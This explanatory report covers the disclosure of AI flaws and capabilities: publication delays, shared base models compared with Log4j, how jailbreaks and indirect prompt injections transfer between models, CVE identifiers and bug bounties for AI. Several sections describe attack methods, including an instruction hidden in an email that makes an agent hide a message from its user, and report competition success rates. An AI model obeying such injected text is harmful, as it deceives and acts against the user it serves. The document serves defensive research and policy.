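| 17 years | 5.9 months | 17 years |

If others are likely to publish within about four months, a three-month delay gains most of what permanent secrecy could, so permanent withholding is hard to justify. Those three months may still be valuable if defenders have something urgent to do. If rediscovery would take 17 years, a six-month delay makes little long-term difference. A developer that believes the capability is both very dangerous and very hard to rediscover has a much stronger case for withholding it indefinitely.

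The speed of rediscovery partly depends on what developers decide to publish. Suppose four laboratories would each take 16 months on average to find and publish a method. Their rates add up, so the average wait for the first publication would be about four months. If three of them agreed to keep the method secret, the average wait would return to 16 months. This supports Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to consider what the whole field should do.

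Another reply is that AI methods soon become obsolete, which is a good argument against withholding a particular model forever. Once the public can download an equally capable model, releasing the older one adds little danger, so its developer could wait until then. With GPT-2, that would have meant a delay of a few years at most.

Rapid obsolescence is a weaker argument for publishing a method than for publishing a model. A software patch stops an exploit from working, whereas a better AI model gives attackers a more capable tool. Later models may also use the same method, as happened with R1's. A developer deciding whether to publish a method should therefore consider what others could build with it, even if the first model trained with it will soon be outdated.

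The most hopeful reply is that people can build defences outside the model. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update. The exploits covered six releases and cost roughly $1,000 each. Browser makers could protect users by shipping fixes sooner after writing them, even though nobody can withdraw GLM-5.3.

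In the model, such defences give a capability a fix rate after all. If they halve its usefulness to attackers every three years, and rediscovery is 5.7% a year, the extra time from publication falls from 17 years to about three and a half. Outside defences also work against attackers who developed the capability themselves, which restores part of the benefit missing from the earlier comparison.

People disagree about whether defenders can move fast enough. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic, calls this overstated because hospitals can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

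Each point seems right for some defenders. A browser maker might get a lot done in six months, but a hospital with old equipment might need years. A delay is most useful when particular defenders know about the capability, have a definite job to finish and can say roughly how long it will take. If nobody is working on a defence, the delay only postpones the harm. If no good defence is likely, as with a recipe for a virus that resists vaccines, the choice is whether to publish at all.

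A developer often won't know how soon others will find a capability or how quickly defences will improve. It can extend a delay if new evidence is worrying, but it can't take back a release. In the meantime, it can offer the model as an online service, watch for misuse and ban people who attack others with it. The delay also has drawbacks, since researchers can't study the weights and hospitals can't run the model on their own computers to keep patient data private.

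## What changes when many products share one base model

It is fairly easy to work out whom to warn about a flaw in one company's X-ray program, but much harder when thousands of products contain the same flawed part. Security specialists were arguing about this problem long before companies built products on shared AI models.

### One operating system, one library

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) warned that the dominance of Microsoft Windows had turned the world's computers into a monoculture, like a farm with a single crop. Its main concern was cascading attacks, in which each infected computer attacks others. The Nimda and Slammer worms had spread quickly because the software on the next machine was so predictable. Spare computers don't help if they have the same flaw, so the paper recommended using a variety of systems.

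A trade group that had warned against Microsoft's dominance during the company's antitrust case published the paper. Daniel Geer lost his job at the consulting company @Stake after co-writing it, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

In *Monoculture*, a printed debate with Geer, Dave Aucsmith replied that variety is expensive. An airline standardises its fleet to make it cheaper to buy and maintain, rather than buying as many types of aircraft as possible in case a design defect grounds one of them.

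Schneier, one of the seven authors, later criticized their argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He pointed out that computers with the same operating system still have different firewalls, antivirus programs and patches. The Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. He also thought two operating systems were little better than one, and contrasted them with South American potatoes, which are protected by having hundreds of varieties. An office that runs two systems is open to attacks on either, and its staff may not know how to secure both.

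*The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) recommended keeping the monoculture but having each computer automatically vary its copy of the software. Operating systems do this by randomizing where programs sit in memory, which is the protection that the vLLM bug weakened. Downloaded copies of an AI model's weights, however, are normally identical until somebody trains them further.

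Log4j is a good example of a shared part that is hard to fix. It is a free library that records what a Java program does, and thousands of other software packages contain it. On 24 November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba privately reported a flaw that let attackers run their own code on a server. The volunteers who maintain Log4j worked on the fix in public because they thought the library had too many users for an embargo to be practical. On 9 December, a security company posted a partly obscured screenshot of an exploit, and the maintainers released the fix the next day, earlier than planned.

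Log4j's maintainers didn't know who used it, and many users were unaware they had it. One US government department spent 33,000 hours dealing with the Log4j flaw, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). The Board found fewer attacks than many experts had predicted, although few organisations kept good records. It expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for "a decade or longer".

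That forecast looks reasonable so far. The software company Sonatype counts downloads from Maven Central, a public archive of Java libraries. Vulnerable versions made up 40% of Log4j downloads in 2022 and 13% in 2024, according to SC Media's *Vulnerable instances of log4j still being used nearly 3 years later* (2024). The share was still about 13% in 2025, or roughly 40 million downloads, according to Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk* (2025). Developers often hadn't chosen Log4j themselves but used another library that depended on it.

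The number of downloads isn't the number of installations, though, and a count of programs gives a lower figure. ITPro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?* cites a December 2023 study of more than 38,000 applications that found 2.8% used a version with the original flaw. Another 32% used an older generation of Log4j that had been out of support since 2015 and had its own unfixed flaws.

### How AI products come to share a weakness

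Some companies build a product by sending each customer's question to a model that another company hosts. Others download a general-purpose model, called a base model, and fine-tune it by training it further on their own examples. Two models can also share a weakness because their developers used similar data or methods, even when neither is a copy of the other.

After the Log4j vulnerability, the Cyber Safety Review Board recommended better tools for producing a "software bill of materials", a list of the components in a product. A similar list for AI products would reveal only some of the connections between products that share a base model.

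| What the products share | Example | Would an inventory reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| A hosted model | Two tutoring apps send questions to the same online model | Yes, if it names the model and version |
| Copied weights | A bank and a hospital each fine-tune Llama 3.1 | Yes, if it names the original model |
| Training data | Two developers train on the same web pages, or one trains on the other's outputs | Only if it covers data, which many developers keep secret |
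| Training methods | Two developers reward their models in similar ways for following instructions | Probably not, since a method isn't a component |

Fine-tuned models keep much of what was in the original. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) compares Llama 3.1 with Foundation-Sec, a version fine-tuned for cybersecurity. When Foundation-Sec decides whether to block a suspicious command, it relies on internal mechanisms that were already in Llama. Fine-tuning changed how heavily the model used different parts of them and added some new associations.

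But an attack that works on a base model may not work on a model that inherits its weakness. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) reports that images that made a base model misbehave often failed on fully fine-tuned versions of it. The researchers then designed images to keep working if the base model's weights changed slightly, and these transferred well to fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning therefore provides some of the variety that Birman and Schneider wanted, but an attacker who has the base model can plan for it.

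Fine-tuning can also add weaknesses. Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) found in *Accidental Vulnerability* that training a model on specialist data can accidentally make it easier to attack. A hospital that fine-tunes Llama therefore can't assume that Meta's tests of Llama, or reports of flaws in it, apply to the hospital's version.

### Do attacks on one model work on others?

The strings of characters that worked on both open and closed models date from 2023, when Zou and colleagues found them, and developers have changed their models a great deal since then. The best recent evidence comes from a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

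An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. For example, if a user asks an agent to check for urgent messages, text hidden in an advertisement might get it to mark an important message as read and leave it out of the summary. In most of the competition's 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models from nine developers, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

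The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

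*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the same pattern in an earlier competition with 22 models and 1.8 million attempts. Models from the same developer also tended to have similar weaknesses.

These figures probably overstate how easily attacks spread without adaptation. Participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model before trying it on another, so some attacks were partly designed to transfer. Forty-four is also a small number. On the other hand, attacks sometimes failed when the organisers reran them on the model they had originally worked on, so they wouldn't have succeeded every time even on a perfect copy of that model.

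Other researchers have used a single open model to generate attacks automatically, then measured how well those attacks transfer to other models. *JailBound* (2026) tests written requests, and *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests altered images.

| Study | Model used to build the attack | Target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *JailBound* | Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21% |
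| *JailBound* | Same | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36% |
| *JailBound* | Same | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 41% |
| Altered images | Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | GPT-5 | 26%, compared with 24% without an attack |
| Altered images | Same | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20%, compared with 30% without an attack |

In the last two rows, the image attack had almost no effect on GPT-5, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave fewer harmful answers with it than without it. These results are a reason for caution about the other rows, because a transfer rate of 20% or 30% means little unless researchers also report how often the target complies with the same request without the attack. The image attack's developers attributed its failure to the small size of the model they had used to build it.

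*SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks, reports an average of about 43% for the attack that transfers best. It attributes this to behaviors language models share, rather than to a mistake in any one model.

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) investigated why some attacks transfer between models and others don't. The study applied 33 known kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 inputs, and collected ten answers to each from 20 open-weight models. It also measured how similar the models were by listing, for each of 10,000 harmless prompts, the other prompts that each model represented most similarly internally, then checking how far two models' lists overlapped.

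The more alike two models were, the better an attack's strength on one predicted its success on the other. This held for every very similar pair, though some dissimilar pairs shared weaknesses too. After the researchers trained one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, attacks built on the imitator worked better on the original. Many developers train models on another model's outputs, as the projects that imitated R1 did, and they may be giving attackers a copy of the original to practice on, even if every training example is harmless.

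### Unrelated models, similar mistakes

Models also often make the same mistakes when nobody is attacking them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

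Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and people choose them too. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. In the larger set, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. So as models improve, a customer who buys from two suppliers for safety may get less variety than before.

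Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no public connection between the two models, so anyone relying on an inventory of shared base models would not have expected this overlap.

They also simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If each employer had chosen applicants at random, only 0.3% would have gotten none (0.75 to the 20th power). Some of those applicants were presumably a poor match for the job, since every employer used the same job description. But if the models share a mistake that keeps a good applicant out, persuading one employer to fix its model gets her at most one interview.

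### Telling everyone, including rivals

Someone who finds an attack that works on all 13 models in the competition has to warn nine developers and many more companies whose products use those models. Longpre and colleagues found that companies don't normally pass such reports on, so the finder must contact each one separately.

Suppose each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the attack during the embargo. The chance of at least one leak is then about 9% with nine recipients and about 33% with 40. As with the PHP flaws, the first few recipients can protect far more people than the fortieth.

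The recipients also compete with each other. A detailed report on Claude would tell OpenAI how to make a rival's product misbehave. Dziemian and colleagues dealt with this by dividing up their results:

- **Partner companies** received the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models.
- **The British and American government institutes** that test AI received everything.
- **The public** got the test software and 95 attacks on Qwen that hadn't worked on any closed model.

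This keeps companies from getting attacks on each other's closed models, including attacks that could warn them about weaknesses in their own. The attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 were the most likely to work on other models, but OpenAI wouldn't have received them. The organisers partly solve this by offering to run the full set of attacks on a developer's model on request, so the developer can learn how vulnerable its model is without seeing the attacks that worked on a competitor's.

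The choice to publish these 95 attacks is harder to defend. They pose little danger to customers of the closed models in the test, but people who run Qwen on their own computers are exposed, and the attacks may work on other open models too. The choice mostly protects companies that host their models, and several of those companies helped organise the competition. But researchers need some real examples to study, and these were the least dangerous to release.

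### One repair, or one for every copy

A company that hosts a model can update every customer at once, as any vendor of an online service can and the Log4j maintainers could not. Retraining the model or adding a filter protects every product that uses the updated version, even if the product's makers have never heard of the flaw. In this case the monoculture helps defenders, much as Schneier hoped when he quoted Mark Twain's advice to put all your eggs in one basket and guard it. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 suggest that an expert developer can protect a shared model fairly well, but Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a hosted model and did worst of all.

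A downloaded model keeps its flaw until the person running it fixes or replaces it. Replacing a model is also more work than replacing a software library. If Meta released a safer Llama, a hospital using a fine-tuned version of the old one would have to repeat its fine-tuning and check that the new model still gave good medical answers. Some engineers who couldn't upgrade Log4j deleted the one file containing the dangerous code, but people usually can't find a comparable part of a model's weights to delete.

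A hospital that uses a shared model can still protect the system around the model. Dziemian and colleagues recommend limiting what an agent can do and keeping untrusted text away from the part that decides its actions. For example, an attacker can't trick an email assistant into sending money if it has no ability to send any. Products that share a model often differ in these protections, just as computers running Windows differ in their firewalls. So the companies that build products on a model are also worth warning, even though they can't repair the model itself.

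### A bigger Log4j, or a different problem?

A software security practitioner could reasonably say that none of this is new. Log4j also had unknown users, a fix that leaked early and copies that will stay vulnerable for years. Months after the flaw became public, ISACA's *Decoding Log4j Vulnerability Lessons Learned* counted 2,100 vendors on a government list. About a third had fixed the flaw, and for more than half, the list didn't show whether they were affected or had fixed it. The MD5 weakness reached even more products. On this view, AI needs better inventories and better-staffed coordinators, and hosted models make part of the job easier.

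Someone who thinks the analogy breaks down could reply that the Log4j flaw was in a single library. One team wrote the fix, and everyone else only had to find their copies of the library and update them. When an attack works on models from nine developers, each has to develop its own fix, and one developer's fix may not help the next. The finder also can't look up which models are affected and has to test each one, which gives a success rate rather than a yes or no. If an attack works on one model 60% of the time and on another 2% of the time, it isn't obvious whether the second developer has a flaw to fix.

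When products share weights, the disclosure problem is the same as in software but on a larger scale, and software security practices are a good guide. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) describes a system in which companies subscribe to reports by tag, so Meta would receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3". This should work well for Llama and models derived from it, provided their developers disclose where the weights came from. It would miss a model that has the same weakness but is not derived from Llama.

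The analogy is much less useful when unrelated models share a weakness, because the finder has no common component to point to and no list of affected models. The competition results offer a rough guide to which developers to warn. An attack that beats one of the most robust models will probably work on many others, so the finder should warn several developers from the start. If the attack beats only a weak model, the finder can tell that model's developer first and test a few other models before telling anyone else.

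## Bug bounties, CVE identifiers and what AI has in their place

In software security, CVE identifiers give flaws common names, and bug bounties pay people to report them. AI has only partial substitutes for both, so someone who finds an attack that works on several companies' models has to make sure the companies all recognise it as the same flaw, and may do this work unpaid.

### What a CVE identifier sets in motion

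Spring and colleagues observe that CVE identifiers drive vulnerability management more than vulnerabilities themselves do. If nobody had given the flaw in the dental clinics' X-ray program an identifier, a clinic's scanner might detect the vulnerable version but would have nothing to look up. The flaw would never appear on the list that the clinic's IT contractor works through each month.

CVE identifiers also affect which flaws some organisations have to repair. The US National Vulnerability Database accepts only flaws that have one. When US security rules require federal civilian agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, officials usually take "known" to mean listed in that database. An agency could therefore leave a serious flaw unpatched without breaking the rules if the flaw had no identifier. The European Union's newer database also relies on CVE identifiers, according to Cybersecurity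 Dive (2026).

The nonprofit MITRE manages the CVE Program, and CISA oversees it. More than 530 organisations, called CVE numbering authorities, can issue identifiers, up from about 120 in 2020. Many are vendors that number the flaws in their own products. Others are researchers, coordinators such as CERT/CC, or companies that run bug bounties.

A CVE identifier is only a name, so the clinic can't use it to decide which flaw to fix first. It refers to a particular flaw in a particular product. A separate catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), lists general kinds of mistake, such as writing more data into memory than there is room for. Thousands of programs may contain the same kind of mistake, and developers have to find and fix it separately in each one.

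### What counts as a vulnerability

The CVE Program's rules are loose for such an important program. In 2020 the program stated in its rules that it had no strict definition of a vulnerability, and it left most decisions to the numbering authorities. The current edition, the program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), took effect on 25 August. It includes a definition, which covers damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability and any breach of a security policy, even an unwritten one.

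| Rule | What it could mean for AI |
|---|---|
| The type of technology can't be the only reason for a decision | A flaw in a trained model may qualify |
| A flaw can have an identifier before it has a fix | Nobody has to know how to stop a jailbreak first |
| A record must name at least one affected product | A chatbot has a name and a release date, but a training method may belong to no product |
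| Products that don't share the vulnerable code should get separate identifiers | An attack on nine developers' models might need nine |
| Getting around an inherently imperfect defence normally doesn't count | Many jailbreaks may not qualify |
| An authority that still can't decide should assign an identifier | Doubtful cases lean towards inclusion |

The rule about imperfect defences doesn't mention jailbreaks, but it could easily exclude them. A developer could argue that nobody expects safety training to stop every harmful request, so one that gets through isn't a vulnerability. But the rule makes an exception for defences that are "fundamentally ineffective", and a researcher whose jailbreak works nearly every time could argue that the exception applies.

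A developer can't necessarily block a CVE identifier. A vendor that is a numbering authority gets the first chance to assign identifiers to flaws in its own products. If it refuses to assign one to a flaw that is already public, or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a more senior body in the CVE Program has to decide, and can tell another authority to issue the identifier. This gives researchers something like the appeal that *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* proposed, though only for flaws that fit the CVE definition.

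### Giving a number to an algorithm

Spring and colleagues tried out identifiers for AI vulnerabilities by following two hypothetical ones through the six stages of vulnerability management. One was for the weakness in gradient descent that lets attackers craft misleading inputs. The other, nicknamed "CVE-tee", was for the two trained models that a patterned T-shirt had fooled.

| Stage | Gradient descent | The two trained models |
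|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Researchers carry on as before | The same |
| Report intake | The severity score comes out at its maximum | Scores are again critical, and there are far more flaws to score |
| Analysis | No reliable fix, and few ways to isolate the algorithm from attackers | A definite model to study, which suggests specific precautions |
| Coordination | No clear vendor, and no list of products that use it | No list of products that use the models or their descendants |
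| Disclosure | Researchers publish without warning anyone, while security staff expect a warning | The same conflict |
| Response | Scanners probably can't find it, and the advice is general | Scanners still struggle, but the advice can be specific |

Severity scores show how the usual methods go wrong. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw from 0 to 10 using eight facts, such as whether someone can attack over a network and whether they need a password. Analysts assume a reasonable worst case. That case is fairly easy to identify for the X-ray program, but engineers use gradient descent in many kinds of systems, including ones that steer cars, so the reasonable worst case for a flaw in gradient descent could be a crash. Spring and colleagues assumed no loss of confidentiality and still got 10.0. They suspected that CVSS was unsuitable and recommended a method that takes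 more account of who is using the product. Under CVSS, a contractor who starts with the highest scores would begin with a flaw nobody can repair.

Detection would be difficult too, because scanners mostly recognise versions of programs, not the algorithms behind them. Trained models do have versions, but these can be hard to separate. One of the models that the T-shirt fooled has several. Its developers released it for MATLAB, a mathematics program, and later for Python, and other people then rebuilt it for several machine-learning frameworks. Somebody would have to decide which of these copies shared the identifier, and then find out who was using them.

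The lack of a fix causes the most trouble. In 2020, Spring and colleagues wrote that an attacker who knew a trained model's defences could defeat any of them. If so, developers would release every model with at least one open CVE identifier. Many organisations require their staff to fix flaws with identifiers promptly, and staff could not fix this one. This is partly why several analysts at CERT/CC wanted to list the weakness in gradient descent as a general kind of mistake, even though the CVE rules of the time favoured giving it an identifier. The paper did not resolve the disagreement.

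The CVE system has apparently handled one flaw in a trained model. CVE-2019-8760 was a flaw in Face ID, which unlocks an iPhone when it recognises the owner's face. Apple fixed the flaw by improving Face ID's machine-learning models. A CVE identifier can work as it does for other software when one company controls the model and its updates, as Apple did.

Spring and colleagues also thought identifiers might get AI researchers and security staff talking, since each group knew things the other needed. But they worried that researchers who saw an identifier as a black mark on their work might stop sharing their models.

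### The model or the program around it

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that assigning CVE identifiers to models is nearly always a mistake. It compares a model to a database. If a website passes a visitor's text straight to its database, an attacker can type commands that extract private records. The database is working as designed, so the flaw is in the website. NVIDIA thinks a jailbroken model is likewise applying its training normally, and that the surrounding application should have detected or limited the request.

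NVIDIA proposes two tests for whether a problem in a model should get a CVE identifier: whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that broke a security guarantee, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model that an identifier would help people fix it. Attackers can manipulate practically any model they can freely query, so an identifier for one of them would add little to what people already know. NVIDIA makes one exception, for models in which someone has deliberately planted hidden behaviour by poisoning the training data, because the poisoned weights are a specific artifact that people can track and remove.

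This is good advice for an email assistant, because its maker can limit what the assistant can do whatever the model decides. It is less convincing for a chatbot that a company sells partly on its refusal to help criminals. A customer might reasonably want to know that last month's version was unusually easy to jailbreak and this month's isn't. The advice also helps little with open weights, since an attacker who runs the model themselves can leave out the surrounding application. NVIDIA makes AI chips and software, so it has some stake in the answer, but people inside the CVE Program hold similar views. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, a working group on AI drafted a playbook on when to assign identifiers, and emphasised that most problems arise in applications rather than models.

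Sources seem to disagree on how many AI flaws already have CVE identifiers. Longpre and colleagues count only two related to machine learning. That looks too low unless they mean only flaws in trained models, since the vLLM bug also has an identifier. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, sorted records from 2021 to 2025 into attacks on AI itself, problems in the AI supply chain, and flaws unrelated to AI. A count of AI vulnerabilities means very little unless it makes a distinction like this.

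### Twelve places to report a flaw

People can still report a flaw that doesn't qualify for a CVE identifier. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre and colleagues) compares 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. AI developers run some, and security agencies and public databases run others. Six of the 12 illustrate the variety.

| System | What it accepts | Fields on the form | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
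| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems | 7 | No |
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems | 9 to 20 | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities in any system | 23 to 29 | Yes |
| CISA | Security incidents in any system | 28 to 45 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents of any kind, in any system | 53 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents in any system | 19 | Yes |

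Only those three of the 12 accept anonymous reports. Nine have some way to make a report public, and eight share reports with other organisations or coordinate with them.

A nurse might notice that a chatbot recommends dangerous doses of a common medicine when people ask in Portuguese. She may not think of this as a vulnerability, because nobody has attacked the chatbot, and it isn't an incident, because nobody has been harmed yet. Several of the 12 systems would reject her report for one of these reasons, and she would have to read each system's instructions to find out which ones. Even AI researchers who look for flaws often didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

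Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 people from 32 organisations, mostly in North America and Europe, between June and August 2025. People who report flaws wanted short forms, while those who receive reports wanted more detail, often for good reasons. A developer investigating the nurse's report would need to know which version of the model she used, whether she reached it through a website or another company's app, and where she was, but most of the forms ask only for the model's name.

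Recipients also wanted to know whether a reporter had already published the flaw or was about to, because that affects how quickly they must respond. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms include this question. The omission from the other forms is surprising because much of coordinated disclosure consists of agreeing on a publication date.

### Sending one report to everybody

In response, Longpre and colleagues built a reporting system, also called FLARE-AI. It accepts reports of any flaw and sorts them using two questions.

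| | Someone could exploit it maliciously | Malicious use isn't the concern |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm has happened** | Security incident | Real-world incident |
| **No harm yet** | Vulnerability | Hazard |

The nurse's report would count as a hazard, so the form would skip its questions about attackers. The form has six compulsory fields and up to 30 in all. It also has a question about child sexual abuse material. If the report involves such material, the form ends there and refers the reporter to the proper authorities, because possessing the evidence can itself be a crime.

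The website then produces a file that both people and computers can read. If the nurse names the model and the app, the website suggests sending the report to the model's developer and to relevant coordinators and incident databases, and she chooses which of them should get it. The website sends the report through direct connections between computer systems or to official email addresses. She can also download the file and send it herself. By default, the service doesn't keep reports, which limits what an attacker could steal.

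Longpre and colleagues developed FLARE-AI with CERT/CC, MITRE, the AI Incident Database, the model-hosting company Hugging Face, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Several of these have committed to connecting their own systems to it. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC staff review the FLARE-AI reports that reach them and, where they think it worthwhile, arrange disclosure with every affected company. They can also issue CVE identifiers, so a clinic's vulnerability scanner may eventually check for a flaw first reported on FLARE-AI.

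FLARE-AI does part of the job Longpre earlier proposed for a Disclosure Coordination Center. It can notify six companies of a jailbreak at once, but it can't negotiate an embargo with them or make them fix anything. That still depends on staff at organisations such as CERT/CC. There is little evidence yet of how well FLARE-AI works. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had found, and their complaints led to improvements. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to study whether the tool leads people to report more flaws or developers to fix them sooner.

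### What AI bounties pay for

Easier forms don't pay anyone for the days it can take to find a flaw. Software vendors together pay out millions of dollars a year in bounties, and the main AI developers have set up their own. Longpre and colleagues describe several:

- **OpenAI** has a bounty on Bugcrowd for security flaws in ChatGPT and the interfaces that other companies' programs use. People who get content that breaks OpenAI's rules can use a separate form.
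- **Google** covers attacks on privacy and security, including the extraction of a model's weights. It divides attacks through prompts into four categories and accepts three. Content that breaks its policies goes elsewhere.
- **Anthropic** announced a bounty for flaws in its models' safety measures in 2024, but only for people it invited.
- **Microsoft** also has an AI bounty.
- **Mozilla's 0DIN** takes flaws in any company's AI systems and puts finders in touch with the developers.

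Most of this money goes to flaws that software security researchers would recognise. A researcher who steals part of a model's weights has taken something the developer wanted to keep, and the developer can fix the flaw that allowed the theft. But many bounties exclude a finding that a model gives worse career advice to women. A company can offer bounties for such findings, as Twitter did for bias in the software that chose how to crop photographs. The company then has to decide how much unfairness counts as a flaw, which is harder than checking whether an attack works.

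Bounties can also require secrecy. A short silence is reasonable while a developer works on a fix, but a jailbreak may never be completely fixed. If the bounty's terms let the finder publish only with the developer's permission, the developer can delay that permission indefinitely and would then be under little pressure to fix the flaw.

The CVE Program partly addressed this problem in August. Its new rules require each numbering authority to let people request identifiers without accepting terms that interfere with assigning and publishing them. A vendor that accepts requests only under such terms loses its right to decide first whether to assign an identifier. But the rule protects only people whose findings count as vulnerabilities. If a jailbreak doesn't qualify, a confidentiality agreement can still keep it secret.

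### Who would pay for a capability advance?

None of these bounties pays people to report a capability advance. Suppose a graduate student discovers a way to train a model that clones a voice from one second of speech. She hasn't found a fault in anyone's product, so no vendor saves money by hearing from her first.

A worried government or charity might pay a researcher to keep a method secret. Her silence would be worth more the longer it would take someone else to publish the method, but the buyer would have to trust her for all that time not to secretly sell it to another buyer.

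The offer would also encourage other students to look for dangerous methods. Software bounties encourage searching too, but they make the product safer when the vendor patches each flaw it buys. Paying for dangerous methods increases the number of them that exist and the number of people who know them.

A buyer could instead pay for time to prepare. Banks would get the method before the public and could change how they approve transfers. This is a better use of the money, but every bank would prefer another bank to pay, so a government or an industry association would probably have to. The buyer would also want to examine the method before agreeing a price, and would no longer need to buy it after doing so. Google's zero-knowledge proof about its quantum circuits shows that a seller can sometimes prove what she has without revealing it, though proving things about a training method might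 be much harder.

Paying for flaws in a particular defence seems more practical. A bank could reward anyone whose cloned voice gets past its telephone check, and a DNA supplier could reward anyone who finds a harmless test sequence that its screening should catch but doesn't. Both would be buying information they could act on. The student might earn something this way without handing over her method.

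The CVE rules support a similar conclusion. They recognise that changes in the world can make an acceptable product vulnerable, and give the example of faster computers making old cryptography unsafe. Spring et al. mention a colleague's comparison with buildings, which weren't vulnerable to aeroplanes until somebody invented them. On this reasoning, the student's method wouldn't get an identifier, but a bank's voice check might get one because the method defeats it. That could warn every bank that had bought the same product, but it wouldn't help a grandmother who gets a call from somebody imitating her grandson's voice.

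### More reports than people can check

These institutions face a growing workload in 2026, which matters to anyone who wants to copy them for AI. In February, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, predicted about 59,427 new CVE identifiers for the year. Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) gives the forecast's 90% confidence interval as 30,012 to 117,673. By the middle of the year, the expected total had risen to roughly 66,000, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026). The total for 2019 was about 20,000.

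APNIC also reports that the numbers were running more than 46% above the original forecast, which makes the rise sound more surprising than it was. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) measured the 46% against a forecast of 43,757 for the year, well below the median that FIRST published in February. The figure of 66,000 is about 11% above that median and well within the predicted range. Gamblin, who helped make the forecast, attributes almost all of the excess to two organisations that greatly increased their output, and doesn't think software suddenly became less secure.

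The work is still hard to keep up with. Cybersecurity Dive reports that GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software, had published more than 7,000 CVE identifiers by early August. CISA's team was handling 360 to 400 cases at a time. Madison Ficorilli of GitHub said that AI-written reports in the first four months of the year were full of errors. Later reports were mostly valid, which made the wrong ones more convincing, and maintainers sometimes changed their code because that was quicker than proving a report false.

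Officials disagree about whether the CVE Program can cope. Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA expects it to find a way to grow. Katie Noble, who sits on the program's board and works at Intel, doesn't think it can keep up at this point. They may be thinking of different parts of the job. Assigning identifiers is fairly easy to expand because the program can recruit more numbering authorities, and it has more than four times as many as in 2020. But checking a report takes someone who understands the product. At a CVE Program forum on 30 July (CVE Program, 2026), participants complained of duplicates, false positives and unsustainable workloads, but reached no clear consensus on how far the program should change.

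The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the National Vulnerability Database, used to add its own analysis to CVE records, but it has already stopped some of this checking. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in April NIST set aside most of the unanalysed records from before March, and that it no longer routinely calculates its own severity score if the numbering authority has supplied one.

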